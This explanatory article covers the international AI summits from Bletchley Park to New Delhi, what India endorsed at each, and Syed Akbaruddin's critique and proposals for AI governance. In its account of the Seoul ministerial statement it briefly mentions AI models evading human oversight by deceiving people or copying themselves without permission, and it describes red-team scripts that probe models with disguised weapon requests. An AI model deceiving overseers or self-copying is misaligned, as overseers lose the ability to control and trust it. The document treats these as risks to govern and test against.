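# Syed Akbaruddin on the AI safety and action summits from Bletchley to Paris

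## Akbaruddin, the three summits and what India signed

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss what artificial intelligence may do and how to govern it. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in Seoul in May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. The early meetings dealt mainly with "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the serious harm such models might cause. The later ones focused more on investment, access and public benefit. Each summit produced written statements for governments to endorse.

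Syed Akbaruddin, a retired Indian diplomat, assessed the first three summits in *India can reframe the Artificial Intelligence debate* (2025), published on page 6 of The Hindu, an English-language Indian daily, on 21 July 2025. He was India's Permanent Representative to the United Nations in New York from January 2016 to April 2020 and later became dean of the Kautilya School of Public Policy in Hyderabad. He had left government service before the summits began. Two Indian firms that coach candidates for the civil-service examinations published summaries of the article the same day. One of these, Vajiram & Ravi's *India Can Reframe the Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2025), says that Paris "ended in discord" and that New Delhi had a chance to go beyond symbolic diplomacy, though the wording may not be Akbaruddin's. Judging that claim requires knowing what each summit produced and what India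 signed.

### How a summit of this kind works

The host government sets the agenda, guest list and size of each summit, which is not a treaty conference. Britain published five objectives for Bletchley Park on 4 September 2023, two months ahead. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) shows that all five concerned the risks or the safe development of AI. France, by contrast, called its meeting the AI Action Summit and built the programme around innovation, investment, culture, the environment and wider access, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

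Officials settle most of the text before the leaders arrive. Papers from the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, show how this worked for Paris. The Council opened a written vote on the draft on 5 February 2025 and closed it the next day, four days before the summit's main sessions. Every delegation voted in favour of the European Commission endorsing the draft on the Union's behalf. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) labels the step "approval of an NBI", EU shorthand for a non-binding instrument. A government could back the statement without joining the projects in it. Italy voted in favour but reserved the right to decide later whether to join a "public interest AI" platform that the text announced, because it lacked details about the platform.

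The wording can still change at that stage. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft dated 7 February, still had "XX" in place of the number of countries. In that draft, the participants claim to have worked towards a map of existing areas of AI governance, but in the final text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), they only take note of discussions in international forums.

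Governments then endorse the result by adding their names to a list. Officials and journalists call this "signing" and the governments "signatories", but there is no ratification, no body to check compliance and no penalty. A state can also join late, like New Zealand, which endorsed the Bletchley text in October 2024, almost a year after the meeting. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes the governance efforts of these years as "limited, non-binding, principles-based". An endorsement is therefore evidence of what a government was willing to be seen agreeing with, but only weak evidence of what it went on to do.

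### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people attended the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists India, China, the United States and the United Kingdom among those countries.

The declaration is mainly a shared description of the danger from the most capable AI models. Its signatories accepted that these models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of systems they do not fully understand. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and put a "particularly strong responsibility" on the models' developers. They also agreed to build a common scientific understanding of the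 risks and to develop national policies in light of them, which could differ with each country's circumstances. Development received less emphasis, but the governments welcomed policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity, and endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Signing the declaration did not commit India to any particular law.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state for electronics and information technology, represented India. Abhishek Singh, head of the government's National e-Governance Division, also attended. According to IndiaAI (2023), the Indian government's AI portal, Chandrasekhar took part in ministerial round tables on the risks of frontier AI and on sharing its opportunities, and met his British, Australian, Dutch and Irish counterparts. India did not help run the summit, but it had the chairmanship of the Global Partnership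 on AI, an intergovernmental body whose next summit it was to host that December.

The minister called AI the next big opportunity, but in his speech to the plenary he warned against letting innovation get ahead of regulation, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. He also asked for more accountability for harm to users, whether AI or the wider internet caused it. His concern about platforms and their users overlaps with the concern about catastrophic misuse in the declaration but is distinct from it.

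Two further texts came out of the second day. In one, the countries present agreed to support an international scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists India and China among them. The scientific report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, which made it easy to support.

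The other text dealt with testing and does not list India. Ten countries and the EU agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security and society, both before and after release. The governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results where they safely could. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the ten were the G7 countries plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. China was not included either, so having leading AI developers does not seem to have been the only criterion, and the text itself refers to working with governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". It offers developing countries only the prospect of later support in building testing capacity. Nothing in the text suggests that India refused to join, but India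 was not among the leaders present when the summit's most practical plan took shape.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit. Leaders met by video link on 21 May, and ministers met in person on 22 May. The record is easy to misread because separate groups agreed separate texts over the two days. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the hosts kept to the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

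The leaders' text is the Seoul Declaration. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) shows that the same ten countries and the EU that had agreed the Bletchley testing plan backed it, but India and China did not. The leaders treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and support creating AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The same group also backed an annex on cooperation in safety science. Anyone who writes that India "signed the Seoul Declaration" has probably confused it with the ministers' text of the following day.

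India did endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement, along with 26 other countries and the EU. Both the official list in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) and the statement's opening paragraph name India. China attended but did not endorse the statement. Eight countries that endorsed it, including Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, are missing from the list of 20 participating governments in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). That list includes India, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) also counts India among the participants in the ministers' sessions, but neither names India's delegates.

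The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is the most specific on frontier risk of the texts India endorsed in the first three summits. In it, ministers undertook to help identify thresholds at which risks would be severe if nobody took measures to reduce them. For example, a model might cross such a threshold by meaningfully helping a non-state group make or use chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also called for joint research and talent development with developing countries, and for including more of those countries in governance discussions.

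India's later account of Seoul has a different emphasis. In *From Action to Impact* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025), a speech from December, an Indian minister of state described Seoul as the point where ethics, inclusion and responsible deployment became prominent and the focus widened beyond frontier risks. That description fits the three-part agenda, but it omits that Seoul also took the frontier-risk language further than Bletchley had, and that India agreed to it.

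Sixteen AI companies, rather than governments, signed the third Seoul text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) sets out the terms. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, when a risk would be intolerable and what it would do to stay below that level. If no safeguard could keep a model below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. Signatories came from the United States, China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none was Indian. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai joined just before Paris, bringing the total to 20. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such policies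 by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Like the governments' promises, the companies' were voluntary, but outsiders could at least check whether a company had published its framework.

### Paris, February 2025

The third summit was much larger. Participants came from more than 100 countries, and ORF Middle East's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports over 1,000 representatives. India's position had also changed, with Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chairing the meeting with President Emmanuel Macron and giving the opening address at the plenary on 11 February. He also announced that India would host the next summit (Embassy of India in Paris, 2025). That summit, held in New Delhi a year later, ended in a declaration that the United States and China endorsed, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

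Modi began with an example of bias. He told the audience that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handers dominate the training data. He said governance should manage risks but also promote innovation and secure access for everyone, above all in the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. Those countries, he argued, are shortest of computing power, talent, data and money. In the text from the Indian Prime Minister's Office (2025), he called for pooled resources, open-source systems, better data sets and technology rooted in local conditions. He offered India as a working example, citing its low-cost digital public infrastructure for 1.4 billion people and a public-private scheme that gives start-ups and researchers affordable computing power.

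In the speech, Modi listed cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes as risks, spent some time on job losses and raised AI's high energy use. He told those who worry about machines becoming more intelligent than people that only humans hold the key to their future. His government had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but he did not mention the catastrophic harms in the first or the weapons thresholds in the second.

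The Paris statement has much the same balance. Its list of priorities begins with making AI accessible to reduce digital divides, followed by trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. It announces the public interest platform that Italy had hesitated over, a network of observatories on AI and work, and an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. In a short paragraph on safety near the end, the participants commend Bletchley and Seoul, note the voluntary commitments, and promise further work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. The statement does not include the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to bring to Paris.

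The Canadian government's copy lists 58 countries, including India and China, as signatories, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Reuters (2025) reported that the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign, and that Britain cited its national interest while the United States gave no immediate reason.

Of the four countries in the table, only India endorsed the broadest government text at all three summits. It joined neither of the narrower leaders' texts, which covered testing and safety institutes. The table omits the company commitments because no government signed them.

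| Summit | Text | India | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Statement on the scientific report | Endorsed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Statement on safety testing | Not a party | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and its annex | Not a party | No | Yes | Yes |
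| Seoul, 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Endorsed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | Paris statement | Endorsed, as co-chair | Yes | No | No |

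## His reading of the move from safety to action

### What changed between Bletchley Park and Paris

Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit. South Korea dropped "safety" from the title, France chose "AI Action Summit" and India chose "AI Impact Summit". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, pointed out the contrast between the British and Indian names. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes the sequence as "from safety, to action, to impact".

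The agendas changed along with the names. Britain's objectives had all concerned safety. France divided its programme into five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came mainly under trust. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, describes an agenda that had widened to include the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. Paris also had a separate business day at Station F, a start-up campus.

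The summits' agenda began to widen before Paris. According to Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins*, the Korean and French summits both added inclusion, governance and innovation to Bletchley's focus on the safety of cutting-edge systems. The Seoul summit kept detailed language on severe risks alongside the new subjects, but in Paris the new subjects largely replaced it. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides from Victoria University of Wellington, notes that the Paris statement contains nothing concrete on AI risks and does not even mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park.

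Yoshua Bengio's team had published that report less than two weeks before the summit. The *AI Action Summit report*, hosted by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes it as "somewhat out of kilter" with a meeting that "looked to tools not rules" on security. A former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read").

The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, made the bluntest case against the safety framing. *India's Way Ahead on AI*, an article in the magazine *India's World*, recounts that he told the summit to concentrate on building AI infrastructure instead of "hand-wringing about safety". He promised that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide" and that the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries. He also said his government would not stifle start-ups and would let large and small developers compete on equal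 terms.

Two events of the previous month help explain the tone, because they made AI look more like an industrial race than a shared hazard. President Trump had announced Stargate, a joint venture that might invest up to $500 billion in computing infrastructure over four years. The Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a model that performed about as well as its American rivals' models, despite US controls on chip exports.

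### Two refusals, for different reasons

The United States and the United Kingdom seem to have had different objections to the Paris statement. Besides citing the national interest, a British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security.

Vance's speech is the closest thing to an American explanation. He spoke against letting worries about safety hold back the industry, which suggests that Washington would not have liked a stronger safety text any better. Changes that satisfied London might have made the statement less acceptable to the Americans.

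China signed the Paris statement, but so did Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU, all close partners of the United States. The signatures therefore do not divide neatly into an American camp and a Chinese one. Washington and London stayed out of a text that most of their allies accepted, but the summit did not produce a rival grouping around Beijing.

### Akbaruddin's diagnosis

Akbaruddin published his article five months later. The coaching firms' summaries of it sometimes contradict one another. IAS Gyan's *AI Impact Summit 2026* describes American regulation as "heavy oversight", while Believers IAS describes it as a "laissez-faire model", so at least one of them misreports him. The summaries are a better guide to his broad argument, because several of them set out the same steps.

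Akbaruddin's reading begins with Paris. In Vajiram & Ravi's version, the summit was supposed to unite the world on AI governance but instead exposed its divisions. Vision IAS, another coaching firm, also mentions disagreements at Paris, and Believers IAS mentions a lack of consensus. Both link these problems to wider tensions, including the war in Ukraine and instability in West Asia. Those tensions may have made cooperation harder in general, but neither the British explanation nor Vance's argument relied on them.

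Akbaruddin then argues that if governments carry on in this way, AI governance may split into competing spheres of influence, each with its own rules. IAS Score's *India's Opportunity to Lead Global AI Governance* (2025) turns this into advice that New Delhi should look for consensus on shared values, "not rival blocs". Such a split is plausible, even though countries did not divide along those lines in Paris. A company that sells a model in many countries would have to satisfy several regimes, and a country without a strong AI industry might have to choose a supplier and accept that supplier's rules.

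Developing countries, most of which did not help lead the first summit, are central to this part of his case. According to SuperKalam, an exam-preparation service, he asks for their representation to be substantive as well as visible. A government can send a minister to a summit and still have no influence over the agenda, the draft or the plans that follow.

Finally, India can act as a bridge, though the summaries differ on what it would connect. Vajiram & Ravi emphasises India's credibility with several geopolitical blocs, while Believers IAS presents it as a neutral democratic voice between North and South. These are different roles, because mediating between the United States and China requires the trust of both, whereas speaking for poorer countries may mean opposing both. Each has leading AI companies and an interest in keeping its advantage.

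India endorsed the broadest text at all three summits, which is some evidence that it could play either role. But as co-chair in Paris, it could not get the Americans and British to endorse the text. Good relations with all sides helped India get invited and become co-chair, but did not settle a disagreement over what the summit was for.

### Was nearly half of humanity absent from Bletchley Park?

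Vajiram & Ravi write in their summary that "nearly half of humanity, primarily the Global South, was absent from leadership discussions" at the first summit. This figure can be checked with some arithmetic. None of the other five summaries includes it, so it may not be Akbaruddin's.

ORF Middle East counts 28 states at Bletchley Park, about one in seven of the UN's 193 members. Six of them belonged to the European Union, which also took part in its own right. Including the Union's other 21 members would bring the count to 49.

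Counting people gives a very different result, because India and China both attended. Together they had nearly 2.9 billion people in 2023, and the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria added more than a billion. The 28 countries had about 4.9 billion of the world's 8.1 billion people, based on rounded UN population estimates.

The safety-testing statement, which included neither India nor China, gives a third measure.

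| What is counted | Represented | Not represented |
|---|---|---|
| States at the summit, without the rest of the EU | 28 of 193 | 165 |
| States at the summit, with the rest of the EU | 49 of 193 | 144 |
| World population at the summit, without the rest of the EU | about 61% | about 39% |
| World population at the summit, with the rest of the EU | about 63% | about 37% |
| World population covered by the safety-testing statement, with the whole EU | about 14% | about 86% |

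"Nearly half" is therefore somewhat too high for the share of people whose governments did not attend. It is far too low for the share of states that were absent, or of people whose governments did not join the testing plan. The second part of the claim is more accurate, since most people without a government at Bletchley Park did live in the Global South, in countries such as Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Mexico, Egypt and Vietnam. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states to take part.

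The word "leadership" probably matters more than the number. Britain had set the objectives in advance, and attending did not give India a say in them. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) makes a similar point about the series, since every chair before New Delhi came from what the organisation calls the Global North. Paris is a partial exception, because India co-chaired it. The Global Network Initiative describes New Delhi as the first of the summits held outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

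The pattern extends beyond the summits. Mishra (2025), in *Responsible AI & Global Governance*, writes that 118 UN members, mostly in the Global South, have no part in the main AI governance initiatives, and that only seven countries participate meaningfully. By that standard, even many of the governments at Bletchley Park had little influence.

Inviting more governments would solve only part of the problem, because a summit can do that while giving less room to people who might criticise them. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes how researchers and campaigners concerned with safety and ethics moved to side events as the official programmes narrowed. Brookings wants civil society to help design the agenda, and complains of last-day slots in "off-center rooms" and of visa and travel costs.

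The UN has since opened a forum to all its members, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first meeting was scheduled for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with a minister of state leading India's delegation, according to *India Leads at UN's First Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Universal membership resolves the complaint about attendance, but the complaint about influence may remain, depending on who drafts the forum's conclusions and whether the countries with the leading AI companies act on them.

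### Did he welcome the change?

In the six summaries, Akbaruddin does not call the move from safety to action good or bad. He objects instead to the discord in Paris. His recommendations draw on both the safety and action framings, since he wanted countries to share safety tests for powerful models and to widen access to AI in poorer countries.

He seems to have been comfortable with a development agenda. In Vajiram & Ravi's account, he praised the Indian government for inviting students, researchers, start-ups and civil society groups, from June 2025, to contribute ideas for the New Delhi summit. The three goals that emerged were inclusive growth, faster development and protection of the planet. Safety was not among them, and his proposal for a common safety check would have restored it to the agenda. He most likely accepted the wider agenda but thought it incomplete, though this is an inference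 from other people's paraphrases.

That would place his view close to that of the Indian government, his former employer. Its statement *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'* (George, 2025) also paired risk management with wider access, drawing on Modi's Paris speech.

The London defence think tank RUSI took a firmer view in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, arguing that Paris "pivoted to boosterism" when it should have faced the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. RUSI and Akbaruddin agree that Paris exposed fractures, but for RUSI the main loss was the effort to build consensus on the security of frontier models, and more signatures would not have repaired that if the summit's programme had stayed the same.

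The Carnegie Endowment's report, by contrast, treats development outcomes as a legitimate basis for organising cooperation on AI rather than a distraction from it. For a government whose hospitals and schools cannot afford the technology, lack of access is already a harm. Public Digital (2025), a British consultancy, published the impressions of a member of Macron's Global Tech Thinkers group, who liked the number of countries involved and the movement away from traditional centres of power.

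The disagreement depends partly on whether one meeting can do both jobs. Seoul suggests it can, at least on paper. But leaders have little time, and most of the countries in Paris lacked the technical capacity to test frontier models. RUSI's objection is strong if governments could agree on severe risks only at the summits, and weaker if a smaller group can do the technical work elsewhere. Such a group would again exclude developing countries, however, which is the arrangement Akbaruddin wanted to change.

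### Pax Silica and the control of hard inputs

India was not in the initial group of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to energy and logistics. In *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub*, a December 2025 column for the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Akbaruddin argued that the omission mattered because "the countries that control the hard inputs will shape the rules for everyone else."

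His reasoning starts with chokepoints, the stages of production where buyers have few alternatives. The Netherlands controls specialised chipmaking machines, Japan and South Korea are strong in manufacturing, and Australia has critical minerals. Once a small group holds enough of these stages, access begins to depend on membership. In a crisis, members get supplies first, while outsiders face delays, paperwork and higher costs under rules they did not help write. He acknowledged that such groups can also help their members coordinate standards and withstand shocks.

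The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced in January 2025, illustrates the problem. It sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and put India in the second. According to India's World, a company there could apply for permission to buy computing power equal to about 320,000 advanced processors over two years, but would have to accept American rules on outbound investment. By comparison, India's public computing scheme offered a little over 18,000 processors. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, and India had no vote on its introduction or its withdrawal.

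The column takes a harder view of power than the summaries of the July article, which base India's claim to influence on its credibility and its ability to bring others together. In the column, Akbaruddin wrote that "markets get courted, but capability nodes get seats", and that India is a large market that needs to become more of a capability node. He said India had nearly 20% of the world's chip design engineers and ten approved semiconductor projects across six states. For the next two or three years, he recommended processing and recycling critical minerals, along with packaging and testing chips, because India could contribute in these areas without first matching the most advanced chip factories.

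He was relaxed about joining late. India had entered the Minerals Security Partnership, another US-led group, in June 2023, a year after its formation. He argued that capability should come first and that membership was "the consequence, not the prize."

India joined much sooner than that advice implied. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, reports that it signed on the last day of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, about two months after the original declaration and a month after the American ambassador said an invitation was coming. India could hardly have climbed far up the ladder in that time. Bhandari rates it as modest on nearly every part of the American list of AI technologies and notes that its processing power still comes from Nvidia and Google chips. He puts more weight on Washington's wish to spread American technology and contain Chinese alternatives. If he is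 right, India was admitted for its value as a market and a strategic partner rather than for its capability, contrary to Akbaruddin's rule.

India's membership in Pax Silica also complicates the idea of India as a bridge. Nachiappan (2026), in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, describes the government promoting Global South inclusion while deepening its supply-chain partnerships. These aims can support each other if India uses its seat to widen access for countries outside the group, but most developing countries are not members. Their complaint was still current in September 2026, when Malaysia's foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that developing countries must be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", as Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports. Akbaruddin had drawn nearly the same contrast about India alone, asking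 whether it was moving fast enough to count as "a partner rather than a customer".

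## His proposals for the next summit and what became of them

Akbaruddin made five proposals for New Delhi. Vajiram & Ravi give the fullest account of them. SuperKalam lists the same ideas in less detail and leaves out two of the figures below, a 90-day deadline and a target of 50 languages, so those are less certain than the rest.

The summit opened seven months after his article. Seven working groups, on subjects from jobs and skills to trusted AI, had prepared its initiatives. The summit produced two main texts: the New Delhi Declaration, which governments endorsed, and a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

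### A pledge from every delegation

The earlier summits left governments with little to report back on, and their texts were so general that nobody could easily show a country had broken them. Akbaruddin wanted each delegation to announce a measurable pledge for the following year, and a public scoreboard to show who had kept theirs. A country might promise to cut the energy its data centres use or to offer AI-based teaching in rural areas.

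This idea is attractive because governments do not have to agree with one another. The United States and Kenya could make entirely different promises, and everyone would see if one was missing or weak.

The scoreboard's weakness is that each government chooses its own target and how to measure it. A government could pick a target it expects to meet anyway, or a measure that makes it look good. For example, a country could promise to use 10% less energy per unit of computing, then double the amount of computing it does. The scoreboard would show success, although the country's data centres would be using 80% more electricity. An independent body would have to set the baseline and check the figures, but neither summary names one.

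The New Delhi Declaration contains no national pledges and no scoreboard. The nearest equivalent applied to companies, which were to share data by the next summit on how people use AI and report progress through the Hiroshima Process, a G7 scheme, according to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026). India also ran a public campaign that set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 people took a "Responsible AI Pledge" in 24 hours, according to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine. That figure doesn't measure results, as Akbaruddin wanted to do.

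Others had hoped for something similar to his scoreboard. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, recalls hopes that the series would become like the UN climate conferences, with each meeting building on the commitments of the last. Writing during the summit, Sinha instead saw a trade event meant mainly to attract private investment.

### A fund for computing, people and languages

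His second proposal was an "AI for Billions Fund". Development banks and Gulf investors would support it, and it would pay for cloud credits (prepaid time on a provider's computers), fellowships and data sets in local languages. India would also host a competition to build models for 50 low-resource languages, which have too little digital text for developers to train models on easily.

Unlike a good data set, which stays useful for years, cloud credits are gone once spent, and much of the money would go to the large foreign providers that poorer countries already depend on. The choice of backers is also awkward, because development banks mostly lend and investors usually want a return, which a data set for a small language may never earn. The summaries do not give the size of the fund.

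Indian officials proposed a common funding facility before the summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*, but the declaration does not include one. In the declaration, governments "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to computing, data and models. In Singh and Garg (2026), *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the working group behind the charter, described it as adopted and part of the declaration. That slightly overstates the charter's status, because diplomats generally use "take note of" to acknowledge a document without endorsing its contents.

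Garg's group had more than 30 member countries, with Egypt and Kenya as co-chairs. It also designed MAITRI, a platform on which governments, companies and universities would offer data sets, tools, models or computing power for others to use. In May 2026, three months after the summit, Garg said the partners still had to work out the funding, settle the platform's architecture and choose pilot projects. Such a platform can help people find resources, but it creates no new computing power, so it depends on someone with spare processors offering them.

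UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries get access to AI at the New Delhi summit, as UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports. His proposal resembles Akbaruddin's AI for Billions Fund, but a UN advisory body had already recommended a global AI fund in *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024, ten months before Akbaruddin's article.

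The language competition had only a partial counterpart in New Delhi, where AI companies promised to strengthen their evaluations of how models perform in different languages and cultural settings. Those evaluations may show where existing models fail, but the competition would have encouraged people to build new ones.

### A shared safety toolkit

Several countries had set up AI safety institutes by 2025, but the institutes had no common checklist. Akbaruddin wanted India to lead in creating one, through a body called the Global AI Safety Collaborative. Its members would test the most capable models against the same benchmarks, use the same red-team scripts and record incidents in the same way. An evaluation toolkit would be open to everyone.

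A red-team script is a prepared series of attacks on a model. A tester might ask for help with a weapon in twenty disguised ways and score each answer. If institutes in London and Nairobi run the same script, they can compare results, and the smaller one does not have to design its own. A shared incident log would let a government learn about a failure abroad before the same thing happened at home.

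Once a test script is public, developers can train their models to pass it, and attackers can see which tricks are worth trying. This is a minor problem for a test of errors in Swahili but a serious one for a test involving biological weapons. Institutes would probably share the most sensitive tests only with partners they trust, and developing countries might be excluded again. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their failures out of incident logs.

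The New Delhi summit came closer to this proposal than to any of his others. The declaration recognises a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform that brings together "technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices". Preparations began by December 2025, when the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced a meeting on an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South". The OECD collected open-source tools for the platform until 31 March 2026, more than a month after the summit. The declaration does not mention red-teaming or incident logs, and the commons is not specifically for frontier models.

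The similarity does not show that Akbaruddin influenced the outcome. Governments had discussed joint testing since Bletchley Park, and the official texts from New Delhi do not credit him.

Researchers have started some of the same work outside government. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes five initial projects, including multilingual benchmarks and evaluation methods. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission supported the network. He thought people already agreed that AI should be safe, and that the hard part was building the technical tools to test it.

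### A code for frontier developers

Akbaruddin's fourth and most demanding proposal was a "voluntary yet enforceable" code. Companies had promised at Seoul to publish their own safety frameworks. The code would build on this by requiring developers to disclose their compute above a certain threshold, publish the results of external red-teaming within 90 days and support an accident hotline. He presented it as a middle way between American fears of over-regulation, the EU's detailed AI Act and state control in China.

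The code might work as follows for a hypothetical developer, Larkfield. Larkfield finishes training a model on 1 December 2026, having used 3 × 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. If the code sets its threshold at 10^26, Larkfield must disclose the number of operations. It releases the model on 1 March 2027, and its outside testers report on 20 April. If the 90 days run from release, Larkfield has until 30 May to publish the test results. A hospital that encounters a dangerous fault in the model before then can call the hotline.

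The summaries do not say when the clock starts, and the answer makes a large difference.

| Event that starts the clock | Date | Results due |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield finishes training | 1 December 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
| Larkfield releases the model | 1 March 2027 | 30 May 2027 |
| The testers deliver their report | 20 April 2027 | 19 July 2027 |

Only the earliest of these starting points would make the results public by the day of release. If the deadline is counted from release, people could use the model for three months before reading what the testers found, and a model that Larkfield kept for its own staff would never trigger the deadline. If it is counted from the testers' report, Larkfield could gain time by commissioning the tests late.

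The threshold is also missing. "Compute resources" could mean the chips a company owns or the computation used to train a model. The second meaning is more likely, because SuperKalam explains a "compute line" as a measure of a model's scale. Existing laws provide two possible figures. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk, and California's law on frontier AI uses 10^26.

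Neither figure is obviously right. A threshold of 10^26 would exempt any dangerous model trained with less compute, while a threshold of 10^25 would cover more of those models but also weaker ones from smaller firms.

Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as training methods improve. If Larkfield halves the compute it needs each year, a model as capable as its first will take 1.5 × 10^26 operations after one year and 0.75 × 10^26 after two. The model trained after two years falls outside the code, though it is no less dangerous than the first. Thresholds based on what a model can do, like those that ministers discussed in Seoul, avoid this problem. But someone has to test a model to learn what it can do, whereas a developer can estimate its compute before training begins. A code could use compute to decide which models need an early check, and capability to decide which need the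 full set of obligations.

The summaries specify no penalty if Larkfield publishes nothing by 30 May. Governments could refuse to buy from firms that break the code, or use laws against misleading claims once a company has publicly promised to follow it. Without such a measure, Larkfield would risk some bad publicity and could simply leave.

The commitments companies signed in New Delhi were much milder. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, besides the promise on multilingual evaluation, they agreed to produce anonymised, aggregated evidence on how people use AI so that governments can study its effects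 on jobs and productivity. Fortune (2026) calls these "a pair of safety commitments". Better testing in neglected languages could expose weak safeguards, but neither commitment covers compute disclosure, published red-team results or accident reporting.

### A broad agenda and a broad declaration

Akbaruddin's last proposal was for India to keep the agenda broad and inclusive. India could not end the rivalry between the United States and China, but a broad agenda could soften its effects, because a government that dislikes one subject may still find others it can support. But a text that every government accepts may commit them to very little.

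Measured by endorsements, the approach succeeded. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes China, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign the Paris statement. Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, notes that Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text, as did Israel and Iran.

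News reports often give a total of 88 or 89 because countries kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. A copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026) has 89 entries, including Bangladesh but not the other two. Colombia accounts for the difference between 91 and 92.

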